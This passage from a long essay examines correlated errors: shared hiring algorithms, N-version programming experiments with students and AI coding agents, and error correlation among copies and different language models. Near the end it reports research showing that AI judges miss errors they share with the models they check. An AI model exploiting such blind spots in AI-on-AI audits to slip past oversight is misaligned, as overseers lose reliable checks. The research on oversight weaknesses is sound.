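They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and correct, because hiring follows directly from one ranking. With many algorithms, the result also depends on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first. A single audit could then cover the whole market, but the auditor would need access to the algorithm, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell which organisations use the same supplier. Measuring homogenization for individuals also means linking one person's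 results across organisations, which privacy rules may prevent.

Hedden and Raghavan also discuss a later manuscript by Creel about software that screens applications before a person reads any. If all firms use the same screening software, fewer applicants ever get human consideration, even if the number of jobs stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing the screen does little for someone who doesn't get the job. That seems right for one round of hiring, but it is less convincing if interviews give people practice or contacts that help them later. Hedden and Raghavan concede that being screened in can sometimes be a benefit in itself.

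### What many independent judgments add

The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that firms judging separately have more information between them than a single algorithm does, as long as that algorithm is about as good as each firm's own. But a shared algorithm could combine all the separate judgments. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates under three scoring systems: an ordinary shared score, a separate score for each firm, and a shared score that averaged all the firms' separate scores. The averaged score led to the best hires because it used every firm's information in every decision, rather than just one firm's. Separate scores came close behind, and the ordinary shared score was further back.

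Combining the judgments may be impractical, because somebody would have to collect every hiring manager's opinion, and the algorithm would then save little work. The simulation also assumed independent errors, but Hedden and Raghavan expect real errors to be correlated, because algorithms learn from overlapping data and people share biases. Correlation reduces the benefit of separate judgments and of averaging them.

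They also argue that competition limits the harm, since a firm that can find good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks has a reason to look for them. They cite a result that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total quality they achieve is at least half the best possible. They say the gap can be much smaller outside unusual cases.

Sharing results can also stop people from learning. Hedden and Raghavan model 1,000 people who choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the option with the better record so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people stop choosing it and never find out that it is better. In one version, everyone sees all earlier results. In the other, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, so one group's bad luck does not mislead the rest. An observer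 then pools all the results and judges which option looks better. The observer was wrong less often when there were more groups, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that separate groups do better than one whenever the sequence of choices is long enough.

In hiring the problem is smaller, because firms can't all hire the same person and some have to try less favoured candidates. In simulations, firms with different starting beliefs still did better than firms with identical ones, and pooling the firms' starting information did better still on total quality of hires. Many online platforms also experiment deliberately, which reduces the problem further.

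### From hiring to copies of an AI agent

The loss in the two-firm example arises because the second firm cannot hire the first firm's choice. If 10,000 copies of an AI agent each answer a different customer, one copy's answer doesn't use up anything another copy needs. Total quality is the sum of the separate results, so using the most accurate model for every customer gives the best average. The loss could return if the copies had to pick different items from one list, as they might when choosing which chemical compounds to test. Copies that work down the same ranking would repeat its mistakes, except where random sampling makes their rankings differ.

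In the example, the best total came from one firm using the algorithm and the other using the evaluator, but that mixture would not last because the firm with the evaluator would switch to the algorithm. A single operator running the whole fleet can impose the mixture because it controls both choices, whereas separate companies that each buy the same model would need an agreement to do so.

The point about fixed numbers of jobs applies only where the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending and college admissions, but allow that it fails for film awards, because every jury can choose the same actor. Many uses of AI agents resemble the awards in this respect. Suppose ten banks each use an agent to detect fraudulent accounts, and each agent wrongly closes 1% of accounts. The banks have no quota that would make them lower their standards to compensate. If the agents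 are copies that judge the same customers identically, the same 1% of people lose their accounts at all ten banks. If the agents err independently, practically nobody loses an account at every bank. Creel and Hellman's argument therefore applies in full here.

However, independent errors would spread the harm more widely. About 9.6% of customers would have an account wrongly closed by at least one of the ten banks, compared with 1% if the agents were copies. Copies are worse if the serious harm is being shut out of all ten banks, but better if losing one account is already serious. The same arithmetic applies to security when an attacker needs a flaw in only one of ten systems. If each system has a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 9.6% for independently built systems and 1% for copies.

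Hedden and Raghavan's averaged algorithm gives little support to running copies of one model. Every firm uses its output, but its advantage comes from the different judgments that go into it. Averaging many copies of one model removes random variation between their answers but not errors that come from their shared weights. To get the benefit, an operator would have to obtain, run and audit several different models, and correlated errors would limit the gain. The simulation does support combining different models before a decision instead of letting each make its own decisions.

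The result about learning carries over differently, because it does not depend on scarce places or on different models. Everyone in that theoretical model follows the same rule and starts with the same information, as copies of one agent would, and the groups differ only in which results they see. An operator could therefore get the benefit with a single AI model by giving groups of copies separate records of what has worked and comparing the records later.

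## Experiments with several versions of one program, written by people and by AI agents

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why separately written programs may fail on the same inputs, but how often they do depends on how much the inputs vary in difficulty. Measuring this takes many versions of one program and a record of which inputs each version fails on. In the 1980s, researchers collected such records for programs written by students, and in 2026 three teams did the same for programs written by language models.

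### The procedure and its promise

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1977. A project starts with one specification, which sets out what the program must do, the format of the results, when during a run the system compares them, and how it responds if they disagree. Two or more teams then write the program without contacting one another, ideally using different algorithms and programming languages. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voting program outputs the answer that most of them give.

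A group of three versions therefore survives any failure that affects only one of them. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a million. Chen and Avizienis conjectured only that separate programming would make identical faults in two versions much less likely, but some engineers assumed full independence in their reliability calculations. Avizienis also suggested that combining versions that had not been extensively tested might both cut costs and raise reliability.

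*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that already relied on two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Neither system has to determine which program is right, because the crew has backup procedures and trains can stop. Both are still at risk if the two programs make the same mistake at the same time, because the outputs would agree.

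### Twenty-seven versions by students

Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption on a small part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. It combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment had used the same problem, and Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove the ambiguities found in it.

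Nine students in Virginia and 18 in Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal. They could consult any book but not one another. They sent their questions by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, every student got the answer. Each student had 15 worked examples for debugging. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

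Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values, and a program failed if it crashed or got any of them wrong. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and they estimate that a million such events correspond to about 20 years of use.

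The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed. The average program failed on 702 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, or just under 1%. But they failed together far more often than their individual failure counts predict:

| | Observed | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | about 126 |
| Inputs on which three or more versions failed | 704 | fewer than 1 |
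| Inputs on which a majority of three versions failed (average group) | about 37 | about 1 |

On each of two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed. A randomly chosen version failed on 0.07% of all inputs, but on about 1.8% of the inputs where another randomly chosen version failed.

In the last row of the table, a vote of three versions failed about 19 times less often than a single version, which is a large improvement for a system that can afford three programs. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single version. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

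Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and by their preliminary count about half of them involved two or more programs. The faults unique to one program included simple slips, such as a wrong index in a list of coordinates that made one program fail 1,297 times. The shared faults came from gaps in the students' understanding. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. That is correct in exact arithmetic, but the program had to compare numbers to six significant digits, and borderline cases came out differently. Other students tested whether three points lie on a straight line and forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees.

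Two versions with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The missing straight-line case caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the rest of their code differed, although the first program failed on every input where the second did. The cosine fault caused 71 to 206 failures in each of the four programs but joint failures on only eight inputs.

Versions from different universities also failed together, including one from Virginia and one from Irvine that failed on 325 of the same inputs. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other students. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may more easily catch mistakes that only one person makes, so the faults that remain are disproportionately ones that many people make.

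They concluded only that the versions of this program did not fail independently, and that engineers should not assume independence when lives are at stake. They allowed that the method might still reach a required reliability if engineers used more versions and accounted for correlated failures in their calculations.

### The argument over method

Avizienis and his former students rejected the experiment as a test of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), but they chose which passages to quote.

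One complaint was about the quality of the programming. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and the critics thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs first, and that the average failure rate of 0.0007 was far below the 0.27 that Avizienis's former student John Kelly had reported in an earlier experiment. They conceded that Kelly's tests may have been unusually difficult. They had followed the same rules as the critics for keeping programmers apart, and some of their students were 3,000 miles from the others.

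The critics also had a competing result from an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which teams had written a flight-control program in six languages. Only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults measures the wrong thing, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the Los Angeles group had not published failure rates. They are right about the logic, since a voting program compares only the programs' results.

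The Los Angeles specification was 64 pages long and Knight and Leveson's was six, which the critics took as a sign that the smaller problem left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson argued the opposite, saying that their specification was short because it left out all advice on algorithms, while the longer one prescribed the algorithms and intermediate results, so that its programs had almost the same design. A detailed specification gives programmers less chance to misread the task but also less freedom to solve it differently, and any mistake in it passes to every version.

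Mark Joseph, another of the critics, objected to how Knight and Leveson counted failures. If two of three programs are wrong in different ways, no answer has a majority, so the system gives none instead of a wrong one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Whether giving no answer is a failure depends on the use, since the Gothenburg signals can safely turn red but an aircraft that is landing needs an answer. The objection made no difference in this experiment, because Knight and Leveson got identical results when they counted the votes separately for each of the 241 values.

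A later study supported them, and its team included a critic as well as Knight. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues, 1990) examined 20 versions of one program from a project involving four universities. According to the Reply, the team ran 921,000 tests and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. The average failure rate was 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a 30-fold improvement.

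Later work gives some support to the critics' belief that better methods would help. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* cites a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu (one of the original critics) and Vouk, in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure greatly reduced joint failures. But fewer joint failures would not justify a calculation that assumes independence. US aviation rules allow a critical system on an airliner no more than about one failure in a billion hours, and a million tests cannot reveal joint failures that rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify independence at that level.

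### The same specification, given to AI agents

N-version programming was limited to a few specialised uses because paying several teams to write the same program was expensive. Language models remove most of that cost. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification, word for word, to AI coding agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it write, run and correct programs. They used 23 models across five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust.

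Of the 69 versions, 48 passed 200 random tests and entered the experiment. The agent never delivered a program for 12 of the other 21. Five more crashed, and four gave wrong answers.

The 48 versions then ran on a million random inputs, and 27 of them never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. One program that failed on 10,469 inputs makes this excess look milder than the tenfold excess among the students, because a program that fails so often will fairly often fail alongside others by chance, which raises the expected number. Within a single language, the expected number of joint failures was about 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal, but the observed number was 419 for each.

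Most of these failures come from one mistake in geometry. Three of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should do this by finding the smallest circle that encloses the points. In two of these conditions, numbers 9 and 14, many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the triangle is obtuse, in which case the circumcircle is larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

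The mistake rarely affects the final result, because condition 9 is met if at least one set of points in the data does not fit. A false report that a set does not fit matters only if every set fits. This helps explain how programs with the mistake passed the acceptance tests. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests about 92% of the time.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the joint failures to weaknesses in the specification. This seems only partly right for the circle, since the wording is clear and the mathematics is hard, although explicitly mentioning the smallest enclosing circle would probably have helped. Their explanation is more convincing for a fault in programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The specification lets a programmer measure an angle in either direction. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can disagree when the program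 compares numbers to six digits. Four of Knight and Leveson's students had trouble with the same limited precision when they compared cosines.

Using different programming languages did little to make the versions fail differently. Among the 146 pairs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agent systems helped slightly. Exact matches made up 87 of 158 such pairs (55%) from different systems, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) from the same system. However, all 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests ran without a single failure, so the circle mistake was common but not universal.

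### How much came from outvoting one bad program

Ron and colleagues then simulated majority votes for all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average group failed on 131 inputs, compared with 387 for the average single version, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of the improvement comes from outvoting the one program with 10,469 failures. It accounts for more than half of all failures by single versions, and without it the average single version fails on about 173 inputs. The published counts also allow an estimate of how voting would do without it, because they fit a simple pattern in which 18 versions, including the worst one, fail on the same 419 inputs and two others fail together on about ten. A group of three gets the 419 inputs wrong whenever at least two of its members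 are among the 18. This pattern gives nearly the published average for groups of three and exactly the published number of groups that never fail.

| Versions available | Average failures, one version | Average failures, majority of three | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 387 | 131 | 66% |
| Without the worst | 173 | about 123 | about 29% |

Voting therefore removed the worst program's unshared failures but did little against the shared mistake. The mistake is in 37.5% of the 48 versions and causes 31% of the groups of three to fail. A vote among all 48 would have given the right answer, because 30 versions do not have the mistake. If most agents had made it, larger groups would have failed more often.

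Simply running more tests could also have dealt with the worst program. It had only about a one-in-eight chance of passing its 200 acceptance tests, and 500 tests would have caught it more than 99% of the time. But random testing would need about 7,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching the circle mistake in a particular program. Voting still has an advantage when there is no reference program to check answers against, because versions without the mistake disagree with versions that have it.

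One unreliable version may also flatter the students' result, since the worst of their 27 programs accounted for about half of all failures.

Ron and colleagues generated each version only once, so they cannot compare two programs written by the same model in the same language. Their experiment shows how often different models fail alike, but not how often copies of one model do.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

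Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compare programs from one model with programs from several. They started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and removed those that were too easy, too hard or too short, which left 224. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt, about 200,000 in total. The researchers discarded the 40.8% that failed any of three basic tests.

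For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail three tests out of ten, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. If they fail the same three, the excess is 2.1 failures, or three standard deviations. Over all pairs, the average excess was about two standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Failures overlapped more between programs from the same model than between programs from different models. The kind of prompt made almost no difference.

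They then measured how much of the possible benefit from voting survives these overlaps. Suppose single programs are right on 88% of problems, and votes of three would be right on 95% if their failures were independent. A vote that is right on 91% has realised three of the seven possible points, a share of 0.43. The results for the different ways of choosing programs were:

| What the programs have in common | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
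|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Three programs written by copies of one model achieved about a quarter of the gain possible if versions failed independently. Mixing models raised the share, but to less than half, and adding two more versions did not raise it further. An operator who keeps one model and varies the prompt should expect little gain. The independence benchmark is strict, though, because it treats all tests of a kind as equally hard. Even programs written by unrelated teams would fall short of it when some of those tests are harder than others.

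Voting improved reliability, the proportion of problems on which every test passes, only slightly, from an average of 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These levels need some caution because the paper also reports that about 68% of the retained programs passed every test, and it does not explain how this fits with an average of 0.88.

The models' quality mattered more than their diversity. The most reliable pair, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions, but the possible gain is small when a model is already strong. For one pair of weak models, voting with five versions did worse than an average single program, as the probability models predict when most versions are wrong on the same input.

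Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had the same underlying fault, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but these programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. On another problem, many programs ran a loop where a direct calculation would do, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with that timeout, and the strongest models produced none.

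The twelve models do not include the largest available at the time, partly because of cost, and some, such as Claude 3 Haiku, were already old. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, perhaps because they avoided the simple errors that weak models share. It is unclear whether that will continue as models improve, or whether the remaining errors will be the ones that every model makes. Ron and colleagues tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but only on one problem.

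### Pairs in which either program is enough

The second study from July 2026, on software diversity from language models, shares an author with the study by Nogueira and colleagues. It examines pairs of programs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail. It uses three small problems from a contest website. People had submitted many thousands of solutions to these problems before language models were in common use. Fourteen language models also wrote solutions in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

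The study measures how many times less often a pair fails than a single program. With independent failures and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a pair would fail 10,000 times less often. To compare programs of similar quality, the researchers discarded the least reliable ones until the average failure rate of those left reached a chosen level. For two of the problems, the improvement factors were:

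| Problem and average failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

The mixed pairs did best because people and models found different inputs hard, the situation in which Littlewood and Miller's model favours forced diversity. On 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs for the 3n+1 problem, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of those from commercial models. For some groups of programs, human–model pairs even failed together less often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

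The larger improvement factors are easy to misread because most of the programs that survive the filtering have no faults. Suppose one program in 2,000 is faulty and every faulty program has the same fault. Both programs in a random pair then have the fault one time in four million, so a pair fails 2,000 times less often than a single program even though the faults are identical. The highest factors have a related problem. On 3n+1, pairs of model programs in C++ and Java failed 44,378 times less often than single programs, more than twice the improvement that independent failures would give at that failure rate. The paper warns that such figures can mislead when few faulty programs remain.

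This weakens the paper's conclusion that changing the language greatly increases diversity. In the other two experiments from 2026, changing the language brought a modest gain or none.

On the third problem, finding the prime factors of a factorial, the models' programs failed often on nearly all 99 inputs, while people's programs mostly did better. The paper suggests that the models may have got details of the output format wrong. If so, the cause was close to a misreading of the instructions, and pairing programs from different models would not have helped much.

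The study also varied the sampling temperature. On two of the three problems, programs sampled at higher temperatures made better pairs with one another, but fewer of them worked. On Factovisors, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at a temperature of 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5. Temperature had no effect on how well a model's program complemented a human one.

All of these experiments used short, self-contained problems. Nogueira and colleagues argue that versions are most likely to fail independently on such problems, because each has one correct behaviour and no ambiguity for several programmers to misread in the same way. A larger program might lead to more shared misreadings, but it also gives programmers more ways to differ in design. Knight and Leveson noted that many faults in large systems arise in the connections between components, which their experiment did not cover.

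## Measured error correlation among copies and among different language models

In the coding experiments, programs from one model failed together more often than programs from different models. Researchers can measure this more directly on questions with known answers, by marking every answer and calculating the error correlation ρ for any pair of systems.

### Copies of one model compared with different models

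Begin and colleagues made this comparison with four small open models from different developers (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4), each with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each trial had 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each question offered the right answer and one wrong answer. When two copies of the same model answered separately, ρ averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. It averaged 0.40 when the answers came from different models.

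On a two-choice question, two systems disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each is wrong on a share p of the questions and their errors have correlation ρ, they disagree on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). At p = 0.3, independent systems would disagree on 42% of the questions, different models with ρ = 0.40 on 25%, and copies with ρ = 0.68 on 13%.

Copies of one model draw their answers separately, so the correlation between their errors depends only on how φ, the model's chance of error, varies from question to question. It equals Var(φ) / (p(1 − p)), where p is the mean of φ. A value near 1 means the model gives the same answer to a question nearly every time.

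Extra copies add little because a majority of many copies gives whatever answer each copy gives more than half the time, so voting can change the result only where the model's answer is unstable. Begin and colleagues tested larger groups in a simulated prediction market, where Llama agents bet on the answers and the price served as the group's answer. One agent alone was right on 70.2% of the questions, while markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right on 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6%, all too close to the single agent's score to tell apart. The correlation between market agents was 0.70, higher than for Llama copies answering alone, perhaps because each agent could see a price that earlier bets had moved.

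*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found a similar gap among larger and newer models. Repeated answers from the most accurate model in a group had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for answers from six models of similar accuracy. These figures predate a September 2026 correction to the study's marking, so they may change.

### Varying the temperature, the role or the model

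An operator who wants more variety without a second model can change the sampling temperature or give each copy a different role. Begin and colleagues tried both with Llama, and their results show that a lower correlation does not always bring better answers:

| Arrangement of ten agents | ρ | Effective number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at temperature 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 71.2% |
| All at temperature 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 69.5% |
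| All at temperature 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 69.3% |
| All at temperature 1.5 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 61.9% |
| Market, same settings for all | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70.4% |
| Market, a mix of temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66.0% |
| Market, a different role for each | 0.44 | 2.1 | 73.2% |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | not reported |

The entry with the highest effective number in the table also has the lowest accuracy. Raising the temperature lowers ρ by adding random mistakes, and voting can at most cancel those added mistakes.

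Roles such as skeptic, Bayesian and domain expert cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose slightly, but by much less than the margin of error of about five points either way. But *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) found that roles mostly changed the phrasing of answers. It gave three copies of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model the roles of methodical solver, skeptical verifier and concise expert, set them 100 school mathematics problems, and converted their answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average similarity between the three copies' answers was 0.888, where 1 means identical. The two results are compatible, since a small shift in reasoning can change the answer to a two-choice question that the model was unsure about. Nogueira and colleagues also found that changing the prompt did almost nothing to make the failures of generated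 programs less correlated. Roles are easy to try, but an operator should measure their effect on errors before relying on them.

Of the methods that did not degrade the answers, mixing models gave the lowest correlation. But the effective number of 2.2 applies to ten agents that all run different models, and operators rarely have ten models. If five agents run Llama and five run Qwen, 20 of the 45 pairs are copies of one model, with ρ of about 0.60, and the other 25 are mixed pairs, with ρ of about 0.40. The average ρ is 0.49, which makes the ten agents equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Begin and colleagues report about 2.3 for a mix of Llama and Qwen, which would require these two models to be much less correlated than the average pair of different models.

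They do not report how accurate the mixed market was, so their experiment shows that mixing reduces correlation but not whether it improves the answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* shows that improvement depends on whether the models are similar in quality. Across 455 groups of three models on harder questions, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best model in the group, because two weaker models often outvoted it. Among models of similar accuracy, combining three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points on average. Littlewood and Miller's condition of equal quality therefore matters for language models too.

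### The effect of preference training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers. After that they usually apply preference training, in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. Begin and colleagues suspected that preference training makes copies more alike, and they could test this because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights of its Tulu 3 models after each stage.

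For the Tulu 3 model with 8 billion weights, ρ between copies was 0.56 before preference training and 0.80 after it. For the 70-billion-weight version, ρ rose from 0.47 to 0.75. For a pair of models from Princeton, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the starting value is probably too low to be informative. Before preference training, the model was right only 54.3% of the time, which is close to guessing, and guesses are uncorrelated. In the 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model, a later stage of training with automatically checked rewards raised ρ only from 0.80 to 0.83, which is within the margin of error.

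Two copies of the smaller Tulu 3 model gave different answers to about 20% of the questions before preference training and about 9% after it. The training had an effect like lowering the temperature, because it concentrated the model's probability on one answer. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.7%, and the larger model's rose from 67.9% to 78.1%. An operator is therefore better off with the trained model, even though voting among its copies helps less.

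The title *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* is broader than this evidence. The experiment compares copies of one model before and after a training stage. It does not measure whether preference training makes models from different developers more alike, which would matter more to anyone choosing a second model. The four models from different developers had all been through later training, and the paper gives no figure for how alike they were before it.

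The paper is also limited because it appeared at a workshop, most of its models are small, and most of its correlations rest on three trials of 50 two-choice questions. TruthfulQA may also raise the correlation between models, since its questions target misconceptions common in the text all models learn from. Larger studies of different developers' models avoid these limits but have others.

### Models from different developers

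Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, instead measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This measure does not include how often both models are wrong, so it can be high for two models that rarely fail together.

The data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. The leaderboard run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face had 349 models and mostly ten options per question. Wrong answers there matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed on wrong answers more often than chance.

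Sharing a developer made little difference on HELM. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with about 62% for two models from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company raised this rate by nearly 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by nearly 8.

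Models sold under different company names can also be closely related. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. An operator who bought both as a safeguard would have had two models that failed almost as copies do on this test.

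On HELM, the accuracy of two models had a larger effect on how often their wrong answers matched than whether they came from the same company. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 74% of the time. This matters for choosing a second model, because operators would most like to combine accurate models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a hiring market, using 20 models' ratings of how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would be 75% if all the firms used one model and about 0.3% if each ranked applicants at random. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that one shared model would cause. Some of the remaining 20% may have been poor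 matches whom any sensible method would turn down.

In a further test, one model judged the others by comparing their answers with its own, so it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. An audit in which one AI system checks another will therefore miss the errors the two systems share.

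*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, reached similar conclusions with a more detailed measure. The measure adjusts for each model's accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities models assign to every option instead of only their final choice. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

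*Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes the similarity of models' errors to their training on overlapping text and for similar objectives. The models acquire the same blind spots, so when one gives a plausible wrong answer, others frequently give the same one.

### Forecasts and open-ended answers

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, for the probability of 568 already decided events listed on the forecasting website Metaculus. A model's error on each question is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, and it barely changed when questions whose outcomes the models had probably learned in training were left out. Spiro concludes that the three models "function as a single oracle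 with noise" and contrasts them with human forecasters, for whom he cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

The correlation between the errors of GPT-4o and Gemini is less informative than it looks, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose that half of the events happen and that two forecasters each independently pick a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each error, which the forecasters share, and the random number contributes about 0.083, which they don't. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25 / 0.333, or 0.75, which is about the same as the models' 0.77. The models were much better than random, but a correlation of 0.77 does not by itself show that they reason alike. The human figures come from other work and other questions, so the comparison with them is also unreliable.

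Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so an average of their forecasts would be too high as well. The pattern across five subject areas also resembled that of human forecasters before ChatGPT was released, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models learned the bias from human writing, although a correlation based on five data points could be due to chance.

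Many requests to language models, such as for a joke or a title, have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues compared the meaning of many answers to the same open-ended prompts and found substantial similarity across models. Tieman and Markou collected a larger set of repeated answers for *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), with 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 of the same prompts, about 190,000 in all. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. In one case, models from OpenAI and IBM both based their answers on the same pun on peanuts.

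Answers to the same prompt will always resemble each other somewhat, so these figures need a comparison with people. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that different language models' answers on creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's answers were. That similarity would matter to a publisher that wants variety. Tieman and Markou went on to test whether it predicts joint errors.

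### Questions that every model gets wrong

If an operator combines models by choosing one of their answers, whether by vote or with an automatic selector, the result is wrong whenever every model is wrong. The share of such questions therefore limits how accurate the combination can be, and pairwise correlations don't determine that share. For example, if three models are each wrong on half of the questions and the errors of every pair are independent, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 25% of the questions.

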